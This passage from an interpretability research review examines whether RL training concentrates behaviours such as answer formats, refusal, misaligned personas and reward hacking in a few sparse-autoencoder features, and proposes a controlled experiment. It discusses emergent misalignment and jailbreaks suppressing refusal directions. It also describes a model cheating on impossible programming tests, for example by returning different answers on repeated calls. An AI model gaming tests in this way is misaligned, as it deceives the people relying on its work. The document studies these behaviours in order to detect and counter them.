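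The unstable features of different dictionaries span much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ, so instability does not make a feature an artefact. Suppose one dictionary has features along the three axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The second set is also at right angles and spans the same space, yet no cosine similarity between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so no features match under the usual rule. If RL adds activity along (1, 0, 0), the number of features that change depends on the dictionary. The first dictionary needs one feature. The second needs two, each at strength ⅔, and still leaves a ninth of the squared length unexplained because strengths can't be negative.

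Stability also depends on the type of dictionary. In GPT-2, under 1% of features were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, compared with 5% to 12% in TopK SAEs, although the L1 versions generally reconstructed the activations less accurately. However, training an L1 crosscoder again might reproduce the same falsely exclusive features. A stable feature may also have no detectable role in the behaviour, as with the features in Fujisawa and Kondo's removal test, which were stable across seeds.

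Training dictionaries to find the same features also takes far more data than training them to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to the reference's with much less data, but only 2% of features matched at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million. Even these percentages may be too high, because the dictionaries may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be very unlikely.

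The tool-use crosscoders may have had much less data. Training on only the last token of each of 80,000 samples gives at most 80,000 different activation vectors per model, about a sixtieth of the smallest amount that Ghosh and colleagues tested.

### Dictionaries of another size or type

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity favours the second solution because it activates fewer features. If RL made the model react to anything blue, one feature would change in the small dictionary and three in the larger one.

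Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this example to explain what they found in GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 features. Larger dictionaries contained some features that the smaller ones lacked altogether, and others that recombined existing ones. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large dictionary. It split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", but explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. A claim that one feature carries a behaviour therefore needs testing at several dictionary sizes. In the Delta-Crosscoder tests, one or two dominant features became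 about six when the dictionary grew.

Du and colleagues varied the type of dictionary instead, training five types on the same activations from the mathematics run. Among the sparse types, the directions that RL amplified most in one dictionary had a best cosine similarity of about 0.30 with those in another. Random directions scored 0.05, and other researchers require 0.7 for a match. The comparison may have missed some matches, because the researchers seem to have searched only short lists of top features. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, 0.05 is the score expected from the best of about 25 random directions, while the best of 12,288 would score about 0.10. The general pattern was more consistent than the individual directions, with formatting features growing and content features shrinking in every type of dictionary.

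### Repeating the RL run

Du and colleagues also compared RL runs that differed in their problems, settings or algorithm. Besides GRPO, they used REINFORCE, which is close to the plain policy gradient, and RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Across the algorithms, feature drift had an average rank correlation of 0.42 and was positively correlated in every pair of runs. This average may understate the agreement among the features that matter, because it covers the whole dictionary and most features barely changed.

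The table gives the change in mean activation for five of the most prominent features.

| Feature | GRPO, hard problems | GRPO, mixed problems | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,974 | +0.47 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| 5,997 | +0.25 | +0.51 | +0.21 |
| 9,724 | +0.20 | +0.52 | +0.13 |
| 11,240 | +0.28 | +0.63 | +0.11 |
| 924 | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

Every feature moved in the same direction in all three runs, but by very different amounts. Feature 11,240 had the second-largest increase in both GRPO runs and the smallest of the four under REINFORCE. The lists of most suppressed features under GRPO and REINFORCE had an overlap of 0.61 (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either), compared with only 0.28 for the most amplified features. If each list had 20 features, this would mean about 15 shared suppressed features and 9 shared amplified ones. Developers would most want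 to use the amplified features, because adding them to the base model reproduced the answer format, but these were less consistent than the suppressed ones.

Part of the difference may arise because the REINFORCE run hardly learned the format and therefore didn't amplify the format features much. In what appears to be the same pair of set-ups, GRPO raised strict accuracy on GSM8K by 12 points and REINFORCE by only 2. If this explanation is right, the low overlap supports the link between these features and the behaviour. Feature 924, which responds to the people, objects and units in a problem, fell furthest under REINFORCE, so suppressing it evidently isn't enough to teach the format.

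Du and colleagues report no pair of runs that differed only in their random seed, so the 0.42 is hard to interpret. If two such GRPO runs had a correlation of 0.45, the choice of algorithm would hardly matter, while a correlation of 0.9 would mean that it matters a great deal. All the algorithms also seem to have started from the same model, so some of the agreement may come from how that model already behaved. The base model may already have relied on the arithmetic features too, which could explain why ablating them did similar damage under four algorithms.

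### Features that come and go during training

Shi, Han and colleagues compared five checkpoints from each of their RL and SFT runs with the base model, training a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. They listed the 50 features most specific to each checkpoint. Successive lists shared many features during SFT, but almost none during RL until late in training. The contrast also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers conclude that RL keeps changing which features matter most. If that were right, a feature set found at one checkpoint could soon be out of date.

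The conclusion depends on how the researchers identified the same feature in two crosscoders. They describe no matching step, and they warn elsewhere that feature numbers in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. If they had compared unrelated crosscoders by number, SFT should also have shown almost no overlap, because two random lists of 50 features from a dictionary of, say, 32,768 would share 0.08 features on average. The high overlap during SFT suggests that either the crosscoders started from the same random weights, so features tended to keep their numbers, or the researchers did match the features.

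Even with perfect matching, much of the turnover during RL could be noise. The top SFT features scored far above the rest, so small errors would not have changed the list, but after RL nearly all scores were close to 0.5. If the 50th feature scores 0.53 and the 1,000th scores 0.52, an error of 0.02 in each score is enough to replace most of the list. Noise would also explain why the overlap rose late in training, when the RL model had moved further from the base model.

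Du and colleagues avoid the matching problem by using a frozen dictionary, and in their run 86% of the growth in amplified features came before step 50. They describe the drift as gradual, but they saved checkpoints only every 50 steps, so the course of this growth before the first checkpoint is unknown. Their cosine learning rate schedule can't account for such an early change. If the rate fell to zero over the 600 steps, the first 50 would contribute only about 17% of the learning rate summed over the run.

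Shi, Han and colleagues compared checkpoints about 73 steps apart. If their run had followed the same course, the list should have largely settled by the first checkpoint. The two studies used different models, layers and measures, so both results could be correct for their own runs. But a frozen dictionary is better suited to this question, and the results from it don't support the idea that RL keeps replacing its main features.

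### Other tasks and larger models

Most of the evidence across tasks comes from tasks that resemble one another. Shi, Han and colleagues drew their 50 and 16 common features from lists, some of which overlapped by more than 80%, but all five tests were multiple choice.

The format learned in the mathematics run carried over to other problems, though less strongly. In one of Du and colleagues' models, training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy by 23 points on GSM8K and by 13 on MATH-500. Lenient accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 3 points, so most of the strict gain there came from the format. The arithmetic features were too specific to arithmetic for a developer to use as a general control for reasoning.

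Du and colleagues found the same kinds of amplified features in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In all three models, these features respond to paragraph breaks and mathematical or markdown delimiters. The matching descriptions don't show that a small set of features carries the behaviour in each model. Causal tests gave clear results only at 1.5 billion parameters and were inconclusive at the two larger sizes. Unlike the other two runs, the 7-billion-parameter run trained a small adapter instead of all the weights.

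Larger models come with larger dictionaries, and larger dictionaries trained from different seeds have a smaller share of their features in common. Paulo and Belrose saw this share fall in Pythia as they enlarged the dictionary, and it was lower in Llama 3 8B than in smaller models with proportionally sized dictionaries. Finding the same feature twice therefore seems to be harder in larger models, where developers would most want run-time control. Steering tool use worked at most layers of one 3-billion-parameter model, but a result from a single model can't show how model size affects this.

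### Refusal: from one direction to many

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that ablating one direction in a model's activations suppressed its refusals of harmful requests, and that adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. Most studies of RL features have not tested both removal and insertion.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) then found that many directions work. It searched for a cone, a set of directions of the form

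$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

in which every mixture of the basis directions $b_i$ controls refusal. Cones of up to five dimensions turned up in every model tested. This doesn't establish that a model uses five dimensions whenever it refuses, because the search optimised for directions that work as interventions. It does rule out the idea that only one direction can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes a further division, found by Zhao and colleagues in 2025, between a direction for recognising harm and one for refusing. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

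In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extended the question to eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests for illegal help, questions with missing information and tasks the model cannot perform. For each kind, they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on prompts that called for a refusal. Pairs of the resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

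Steering made these directions look interchangeable. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any of them made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should have refused and at least 93% of those it should have answered. Because the model refused almost everything, these rates can't show whether the directions differ. Weaker steering gave a broadly similar trade-off, although directions from some non-safety categories took effect more slowly. The directions also produced different styles of refusal, from moral objections to brief expressions of confusion.

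Ablation separated them much more clearly. The table shows, for each model, the percentage of previously refused prompts that it no longer refused after Joad and colleagues ablated a direction.

| Source of the ablated direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 1.8 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| Help with crimes | 14.1 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
| Tasks the model cannot perform | 3.1 | 14.5 | 0.9 |
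| Harmless prompts refused by mistake | 4.0 | 32.9 | 73.5 |
| All eleven kinds mixed | 81.1 | 69.5 | 87.1 |

The paper also reports that ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma. The mixed direction has a large advantage in two of the three models, and simple geometry could explain it. If the direction for each kind of refusal combines a common component with an equally strong component of its own, and all these components are at right angles to each other, then any two of the eleven directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what the researchers measured. Ablating one direction would then remove only half of the common component. Ablating the average of all eleven would remove eleven twelfths of it, because the individual components largely average out.

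Joad and colleagues found a small core of SAE features common to many kinds of refusal, and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Steering worked best with about ten features and gave unstable results with fewer.

Arditi and colleagues' intervention therefore still works, provided the direction comes from a broad sample of refusals, but later evidence contradicts their description of refusal as a single direction. These studies examined finished chat models and did not separate the effect of RL from that of other training, so they provide a precedent for the method more than an example of RL condensing a behaviour.

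### The misaligned persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, comes closer to RL. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, and it then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had raised their activity on 44 test prompts, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

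The most effective feature ranked only tenth by increase in activity, which is a reason not to judge a feature's importance by that increase alone. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature, and it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. It has passed more checks than most features in this literature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its increase in activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one, across bad advice in several fields.

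The feature doesn't account for the whole behaviour. Sarcasm features were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, while an understatement feature was more active in those trained on subtly wrong advice. Amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas amplifying a sarcasm feature could increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of harmful behaviours found in any of the fine-tuned models. In the Delta-Crosscoder tests on six other misaligned models, steering with one feature again raised or lowered harmful advice, which offers some independent support that a single feature can influence the behaviour.

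All of these feature results come from SFT. Wang and colleagues also used RL to train the reasoning model o3-mini, rewarding wrong answers in four fields, and this too led to broad misalignment. The misalignment was stronger in versions without safety training, a difference that did not appear with SFT. The evidence for a persona in these RL models comes from their written reasoning, where they sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". These mentions suggest a similar mechanism, but they aren't measurements of a feature. Feature 10 also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The feature may therefore respond to more than the behaviour the researchers selected it for.

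The researchers encoded all the GPT-4o models with one SAE, so the agreement between the models doesn't show that another dictionary would contain the same feature. With 2.1 million features, a second SAE might well divide this part of the activation space differently. The persona features have more similar directions than random features do, so they may belong to a common region that other dictionaries would also cover, with a different number of features.

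## Experiments that would confirm or refute the claim

One experiment could test every part of the claim for a chosen behaviour, and most of its components already exist in separate studies. A laboratory would train all the models itself, so it knew the starting point of every run. It would set its scores and thresholds before looking at any features. An open model of 1 to 7 billion parameters would be small enough to train dozens of times.

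### Behaviours and training runs

The laboratory should name a format, a skill and a disposition in advance and score each separately. The format score could be the tag rate that Du and colleagues measured, and the skill score could be their lenient accuracy on arithmetic problems. The score for the disposition, reward hacking on programming tasks, could be the share of programs that detect the tests and return the expected outputs without solving the problem.

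A test for reward hacking also needs a comparison set. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measures a planted behaviour both on prompts that contain its trigger and on matching prompts that don't, because a model may have learned to show the behaviour everywhere. For reward hacking, the trigger would be a visible test file. Token limits also need to be high enough for the models to finish their answers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compared six frontier models and had to repeat the analysis with higher limits because some answers had been cut off.

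The laboratory would do fifteen RL runs for each behaviour, five each with GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, all from the same starting model but with different random seeds. It would also train SFT models on the RL models' successful answers, with matched learning rates and numbers of updates, and train a few models with random rewards.

All of these runs should update the same weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used SFT to train Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When they trained a small adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same examples. If a study compared RL on all the weights with SFT on an adapter, researchers could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of RL.

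### Dictionaries and prompts

Twelve dictionaries would cover the main choices: two sizes, three random seeds, and training text with or without examples of the behaviour. To save computing time, the laboratory could train all twelve for one run of each algorithm and only two for each remaining run.

Researchers should use the dictionaries' scores only to choose which features to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating apparently exclusive features as hypotheses, partly because current dictionaries can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

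Good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three common types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of those features. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) also cites tests in which random features did about as well as trained SAEs, including at editing a model's behaviour. The experiment therefore needs a thirteenth dictionary, made of random directions, for comparison.

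The laboratory should split its prompts into three groups: one for choosing features, one for settling remaining choices such as the layer, and one, used only once, for the final measurement. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that choosing and measuring on the same data, called circular analysis or "double dipping", distorts the statistical test. Jalal-Kamali avoided this by finding a direction for one style of response in Llama 3.3 70B with half of the items and testing it on the other half. Adding the direction raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%, and ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half. When he swapped the halves and repeated the ablation, the effect was stronger, and the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the first.

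The analysis should be fixed in advance because reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied such choices in a study of circuits and found that the conclusions had a flip rate of 0.73. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, removed only 0.14 of that. The laboratory should therefore report results from every dictionary, not just the best one.

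The plan could be registered in the same way as in *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of rules that models learn and lose during pretraining. Its researchers committed every metric, threshold and prediction to version control before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read it. They also trained models from three extra seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication. Of their predictions, 22 held and 12 failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a numerical threshold in advance prevents researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

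### Two curves with a common endpoint

At each token, both models would read the text written so far, and a shared dictionary would give the strength of every feature in each model. The laboratory would then transfer only the change that RL made:

$$h^B \leftarrow h^B + \sum_{j\in S}(f_j^R-f_j^B)\,d_j, \qquad h^R \leftarrow h^R - \sum_{j\in S}(f_j^R-f_j^B)\,d_j .$$

The first operation inserts the feature's change into the base model $B$, and the second removes it from the RL model $R$. Suppose a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 1 in the base model and 3 in the RL model. Insertion adds (1.2, 1.6) to the base model's vector, and removal subtracts the same amount from the RL model's. Setting the feature to zero would subtract (1.8, 2.4), a third of which was already present before RL. In a crosscoder, the transferred term is $f_j(d_j^R-d_j^B)$.

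This method has no steering strength to tune, and strong steering is hard to interpret. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered selected features by one, two and four standard deviations. The effect rose steadily with strength in only 51.8% of cases, compared with 46.6% for random features active on the same inputs.

The laboratory would repeat both operations with sets of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 features, and plot the share recovered by insertion and the share lost by removal. The order in which it adds features will affect the curves. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ways of ranking features and found that none improved steering steadily as the set grew, because some highly ranked features had little effect or a harmful one. The laboratory should therefore try several rankings on the second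 group of prompts and keep the best for the final measurement.

Transferring every feature, along with the difference in reconstruction error, makes the base model's vector identical to the RL model's at that layer. This is full activation patching, and it gives the ceiling for insertion. Patching the base model's vector into the RL model gives the ceiling for removal. If full patching recovered only half of RL's gain, the rest would depend on changes in later layers, and a low share for a feature set would be weak evidence about how condensed the behaviour is. A high ceiling is also limited evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, points out that a patch can work through pathways that are normally dormant.

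A set of features that fails the removal test may have a backup elsewhere in the model. To look for one, the laboratory would keep the set switched off, collect new activations from the altered RL model and train a new dictionary on them. If switching off a few of the new features removed the rest of the behaviour, the behaviour would still be condensed, but in two copies. If the laboratory repeated the process and each new dictionary revealed features whose removal reduced the behaviour a little more, the behaviour would probably be spread out.

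### Controls

Each comparison below addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Comparison | Conclusion if it works as well as the feature set |
|---|---|
| Random features, equally active and with an equally large total effect on the activations | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |
| The same number of features from the random dictionary | Learning the dictionary contributed nothing |
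| Average difference between the two models' activations, added as one vector | The behaviour is compressible, and the dictionary isn't needed to produce it |
| Tuned prompt for the base model | The base model could already do it |
| Model trained with random rewards | The behaviour didn't need an informative reward |
| SFT model | The behaviour didn't need RL |

Comparing against random features matters most when the behaviour is rare. Drake and Eberstadt transferred a "misaligned persona" direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, and 2.83% of the second model's answers became misaligned. Random directions of the same length produced about 1.1%, so roughly two fifths of the apparent effect wasn't specific to the persona. Their removal result is easier to interpret because ablating a model's own direction cut its misalignment from 21% to 10%.

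*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do interpretability research, includes this control in its steering score by subtracting the higher of the unsteered and random-direction results. If the base model shows a behaviour 10% of the time without steering, a random direction raises that to 30%, and a feature raises it to 60%, the feature's net effect is 30 points rather than 50.

The tuned prompt is there to detect elicitation, and features don't have to beat it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAE steering could come close to training an adapter, but describes prompting as hard to match because models are trained to respond to prompts. The laboratory should spend as much effort on the prompt as on choosing features, and tune both on the same set of prompts.

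A set of features that passes should also work on a different kind of input. For example, if the model learned a format on arithmetic, the set should be tested on chemistry questions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes this check for every confirmed claim, along with a test of minimality. Here, the minimality test would involve removing features from the set one at a time and dropping any whose removal made no difference.

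### Models with a known answer

All these tests could be wrong in the same direction, because a dictionary would make every behaviour look spread out if it always split behaviours into many features, or condensed if it always merged them. The laboratory therefore needs at least one model in which it knows the behaviour is condensed and at least one in which it knows the behaviour is spread out.

Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark with known features in their abstract and introduction, but they don't describe it or report any findings from it in their results or appendix. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) could be used instead. Its standard test generates activations from 16,384 known features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. A laboratory could generate activations before and after strengthening five of these features, repeat this with 500, and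 check how many changes each dictionary reports. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores for how well a dictionary matches the true features. One compares the learned directions with the true ones, and the other compares when they are active. Artificial activations don't produce behaviour, so this experiment would test only the dictionaries.

Testing the whole method takes a language model with a behaviour planted in a known place. *Gradient Routing* (2024) controls where a network learns something by blocking part of the training signal:

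$$\tilde a = m\odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{sg}(a).$$

Here $a$ is a vector of activations, $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $\mathrm{sg}$ passes a value forward but lets no gradient back through it. The model's output is unchanged, but only the coordinates where the mask is 1 receive gradients. In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers confined learning about the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream across layers 6 to 18. Adding a number to that coordinate then steered the model towards text about California. The coordinate also became associated with related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers hadn't masked gradients for those words.

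For the concentrated model, the laboratory could apply such a mask during RL to confine the behaviour to one coordinate. For the spread-out model, it could divide the training prompts into 400 topics and give each its own coordinate, so that removing 20 coordinates should reduce the behaviour by about 5%. Opening all 400 coordinates at once would not be enough, because coordinates that always rise together form a single direction, which a dictionary could represent as one feature. Training on one topic might still affect behaviour on others despite the masks, so the laboratory should confirm both designs by ablating the known coordinates directly before testing any dictionary.

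Other planted models are less suitable. *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow hidden decision trees and records exactly which parts of the input matter, but not where the model represents them. The experiment should also include Kassem and colleagues' comparison of two identical models as a third case, where the correct result is that nothing changed.

Planting a behaviour in only one model of each kind could be misleading, because the training recipe affects how easy the behaviour is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several methods to plant three harmless quirks in 61 small models, and matched how often models with the same quirk showed it. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles were right 41.1% of the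 time on these models, but only 16.3% on models that had learned the quirks by imitating them. SAEs gave little valid signal in this study. The researchers recommend testing across several recipes and matching how often the behaviour appears. They did not plant any quirks with RL, which they think may leave different traces.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score. The naturalness of their written reasoning had fallen to 46.7%. In both collections they re-examined, one simple tool for reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability. They recommend checking general knowledge, chat quality, written reasoning and activations, and repairing damage by averaging the planted model's weights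 with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

Lowering $q$ repairs more of the damage but weakens the behaviour. The laboratory would have to repeat the ablation check on the masked models after averaging.

### Sample sizes

The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% and 40 prompts, the numbers used for each steering setting in the tool-use study, it is 7.9 points. If ten settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true rate by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or 12 points. Shportko and colleagues compared some of their conditions across 30 settings, where the excess would be 16 points. Using the same prompts for every setting reduces the excess, because an easy set of prompts raises all the scores together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the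 errors, the excess for the best of ten falls from 12 points to about 9. Retesting the best setting on new prompts removes the bias.

For comparing two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, *Statistical primer* gives the number of prompts needed in each arm:

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The two $z$ values are 1.960 for a 5% risk of a false positive and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 65% success rate from a 47.5% one takes 125 prompts per arm. With 40 per arm, the chance of detecting the difference is about 35%. In the tool-use study, however, these figures were gains of 65 percentage points from one exclusive feature and 47.5 from one feature of the ordinary crosscoder. Starting from 19%, the success rates would be 84% and 66.5%, which take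 about 95 prompts per arm to distinguish.

Testing both conditions on the same prompts takes fewer prompts if the conditions mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. If 22.5% of prompts succeeded only in the first condition and 5% only in the second, about 70 prompts would be enough. Rare behaviours need more prompts. Jalal-Kamali calculates that 100 items give only an 87% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time.

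The causal shares are harder to measure than success rates, because each is a ratio with RL's gain $G$ in the denominator. For independent samples, the standard error of the insertion share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sigma_{B+S}^2+\mathrm{Ins}^2\,\sigma_R^2+(1-\mathrm{Ins})^2\,\sigma_B^2},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard error of one success rate. Suppose the base model scores 30%, the RL model 60% and the base model with the features 54%, each on 300 prompts. The share recovered is 80%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 104%. A gain of 60 points instead of 30 would roughly halve that width, so the laboratory should choose behaviours that RL changes a great deal. By the same formula, Du and colleagues' 113% share, based on a gain of 12.5 points and apparently 120 problems, has a margin of about 84 points either way.

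More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. Treating related measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication, and Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance in scores comes from differences between runs, $n$ answers from each of $m$ runs are worth about

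$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 15 runs, 600 prompts and $\rho = 0.05$, the 9,000 answers are worth 291. Even unlimited prompts would only raise that to 300.

The number of runs also limits what "reliably" can mean. If a feature set passes in all 15 runs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it would pass in at least 82% of similar runs. One failure lowers that figure to 72%. With only five runs, the figure would be 55% even if all five passed, so a handful of seeds can't establish reliability.

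### Thresholds and verdicts

No natural boundary separates a small set from a large one, so the laboratory has to choose its thresholds and explain them. These would be reasonable:

- **Share of the behaviour.** To pass, a set needs a share of at least 80%, with a confidence interval entirely above 50%. A set above 50% accounts for more of the behaviour than everything outside it.
- **Size.** A small set has at most 20 features, few enough for a person to read examples of each in an afternoon. A behaviour counts as spread out only if removal takes more than 200. The tenfold gap allows for dictionaries that split one feature into several, as happened when Kassem and colleagues enlarged theirs.
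- **Specificity.** Random sets of the same size should have shares below 10%, and removing the chosen set should cost no more than two points on a test of general knowledge. Otherwise the set may be something that many behaviours depend on.
- **Reliability.** The result should hold in at least 14 of the 15 runs, and in at least 10 of the 12 dictionaries wherever the laboratory trained all of them. The individual features don't have to match, because different dictionaries can divide the same region of activation space differently.

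If full patching at a layer gives a share below 80%, no set of features at that layer is likely to pass, and the laboratory should try another layer or intervene at several layers together. The results for the real behaviours count only if the method classifies the concentrated planted model as condensed and the spread-out one as spread out.

| Insertion with up to 20 features | Removal with up to 20 features | Other results | Verdict |
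|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | At least 80% | Specificity and reliability tests passed | Condensed |
| At least 80% | Below 50% | No larger set tested removes 80% | Compressible only |
| Any | Below 50% | Removal reaches 80%, but only with more than 200 features | Spread out |
| Any | Any | A tuned prompt or random rewards recover at least 80% of RL's gain | Elicited, in addition to any other verdict |
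| Any other combination | Any other combination | Includes low ceilings and planted models with the wrong verdict | Undecided |

A behaviour can be condensed and also elicited, or spread across many features and still compressible. If a set of features passes the removal test but fails the insertion test, as the arithmetic features did, the result is inconclusive.

### An invented result

Suppose the laboratory studies reward hacking on 600 programming tasks with visible tests. The base model exploits the tests in 4% of its answers and the RL model in 64%, a gain of 60 points. One typical run gives these results:

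| Features transferred | Base model after insertion | Share recovered | RL model after removal | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 30% | 61% | 5% |
| 5 | 43% | 65% | 55% | 15% |
| 20 | 54% | 83% | 43% | 35% |
| 100 | 55% | 85% | 28% | 60% |
| 400 | 56% | 87% | 13% | 85% |
| Full patching | 58% | 90% | 7% | 95% |

Random sets of 20 features account for about 2% of the behaviour in both tests. For the 20 chosen features, the confidence intervals are 75% to 92% for insertion and 27% to 43% for removal, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Training a new dictionary with those 20 features switched off yields 12 more, but removing all 32 raises the share lost only to 41%, so the remaining behaviour doesn't depend on a small backup set of features.

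The tuned prompt raises the base model's rate to 25%, recovering 35% of RL's gain, and random rewards raise it to only 5%, so RL isn't mainly eliciting a behaviour the base model already had. The SFT model reaches 61% with similar curves, so the behaviour doesn't depend on learning by RL. The average-difference vector alone raises the base model's rate to 50%, recovering 77% of the gain, not much less than the 20 features recover. In the other runs and dictionaries, removal needs 250 to 700 features to reach 80%.

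The verdict is that reward hacking is spread out in these RL models, although inserting 20 features can produce it in the base model. A study that tested only insertion would have reported that those 20 features carry the behaviour. The verdict would have been that the behaviour is condensed if removing the same features had lowered the RL model's rate to 13%, making the share lost 85%, and if the other runs and dictionaries had given similar results.

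## From a small feature set to control of behaviour

If that invented experiment had gone the other way, and 20 features had carried reward hacking, the developer still couldn't be sure of controlling it. The step from a small feature set to control rests on five premises:

- The developer can find the features before the model does harm.
- Acting on them changes the behaviour as intended.
- The side effects are tolerable.
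- The intervention keeps working on new inputs and after further training.
- It has some advantage over a better prompt or more training.

These premises apply to any intervention on a model's activations, so researchers can test them without first finding a condensed behaviour. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on most of them for the open model Qwen3.5-27B in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They steered the model along directions found from labelled examples, not along dictionary features. They also didn't compare it with the model before RL, so their results can't show that RL created those directions.

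### Steering a model away from reward hacking

The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, which takes ordinary programming problems and corrupts their tests so that no correct solution can pass. Some tests require two different outputs for the same input. A model can pass only by cheating, for instance by writing a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer on the second one. The honest response is to submit a correct solution and let it fail. A run could last 120 turns and reach about 80,000 tokens.

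Meek and colleagues started with 103 transcripts, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. A language model marked the sentences in which Qwen moved towards a hack and those in which it declined to. In 24 of the hacked transcripts, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the rest of the transcript from the average on the hacking sentences, which gave a hacking direction $v_h$. They found a declining direction $v_d$ in the same way, scaled both to length 1 (marked by hats) and combined them:

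$$u = \frac{\hat v_h-\hat v_d}{\lVert \hat v_h-\hat v_d\rVert}.$$

Moving along $u$ takes the activations away from declining and towards hacking. The researchers also optimised a vector to make 108 hacking sentences less likely and honest statements, such as "I should not reward hack", more likely. They derived a third direction from passages in which the model cited a written specification against reward hacking.

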